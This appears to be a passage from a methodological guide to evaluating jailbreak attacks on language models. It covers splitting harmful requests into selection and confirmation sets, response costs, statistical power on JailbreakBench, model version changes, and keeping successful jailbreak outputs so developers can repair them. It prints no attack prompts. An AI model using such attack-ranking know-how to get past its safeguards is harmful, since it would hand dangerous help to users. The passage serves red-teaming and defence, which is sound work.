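Selecting and confirming on separate requests can cost less than running every attack on all of them. With one attempt per request, the test of twelve attacks takes 1,200 responses for selection and 1,440 for confirmation, or 2,640 in all. Running every attack and the baseline on all 340 requests would take 4,420. Human labels may cost more than responses, but dropping seven attacks early reduces the number of labels needed too.

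A shortage of requests is harder to overcome. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, and if a team keeps 50 of them for confirmation, it has a 26% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between attacks that disagree on 30% of requests. In that case it is better to choose on all 100, report a hybrid interval and say that the result is unconfirmed. The team could also write new requests, but these may be easier or harder than the old ones, as the new ImageNet photographs were, so a lower score on them would not show that the first score was lucky. The differences between attacks would still be informative, because the team would test every attack on the same new requests.

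The model being tested can also change between the two stages, so the team should run both on the same version and report its exact name. The confirmation score describes only that version. After an update, the team can rerun the finalists and the baseline on the confirmation set. But if the team adjusts an attack after each run, the confirmation set gradually becomes a selection set, and the team needs new requests for confirmation.

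Finally, much red teaming is meant only to find failures. If an attack gets a model to give dangerous help once, and a person has checked the response, the developer has a failure to fix whether the attack's ASR is 60% or 2%. The developer doesn't need a confirmation set to fix it, and waiting for one could delay the repair. The seven attacks dropped after the first 100 requests may have found such failures, so the team should keep their successful responses even though it no longer needs their scores.
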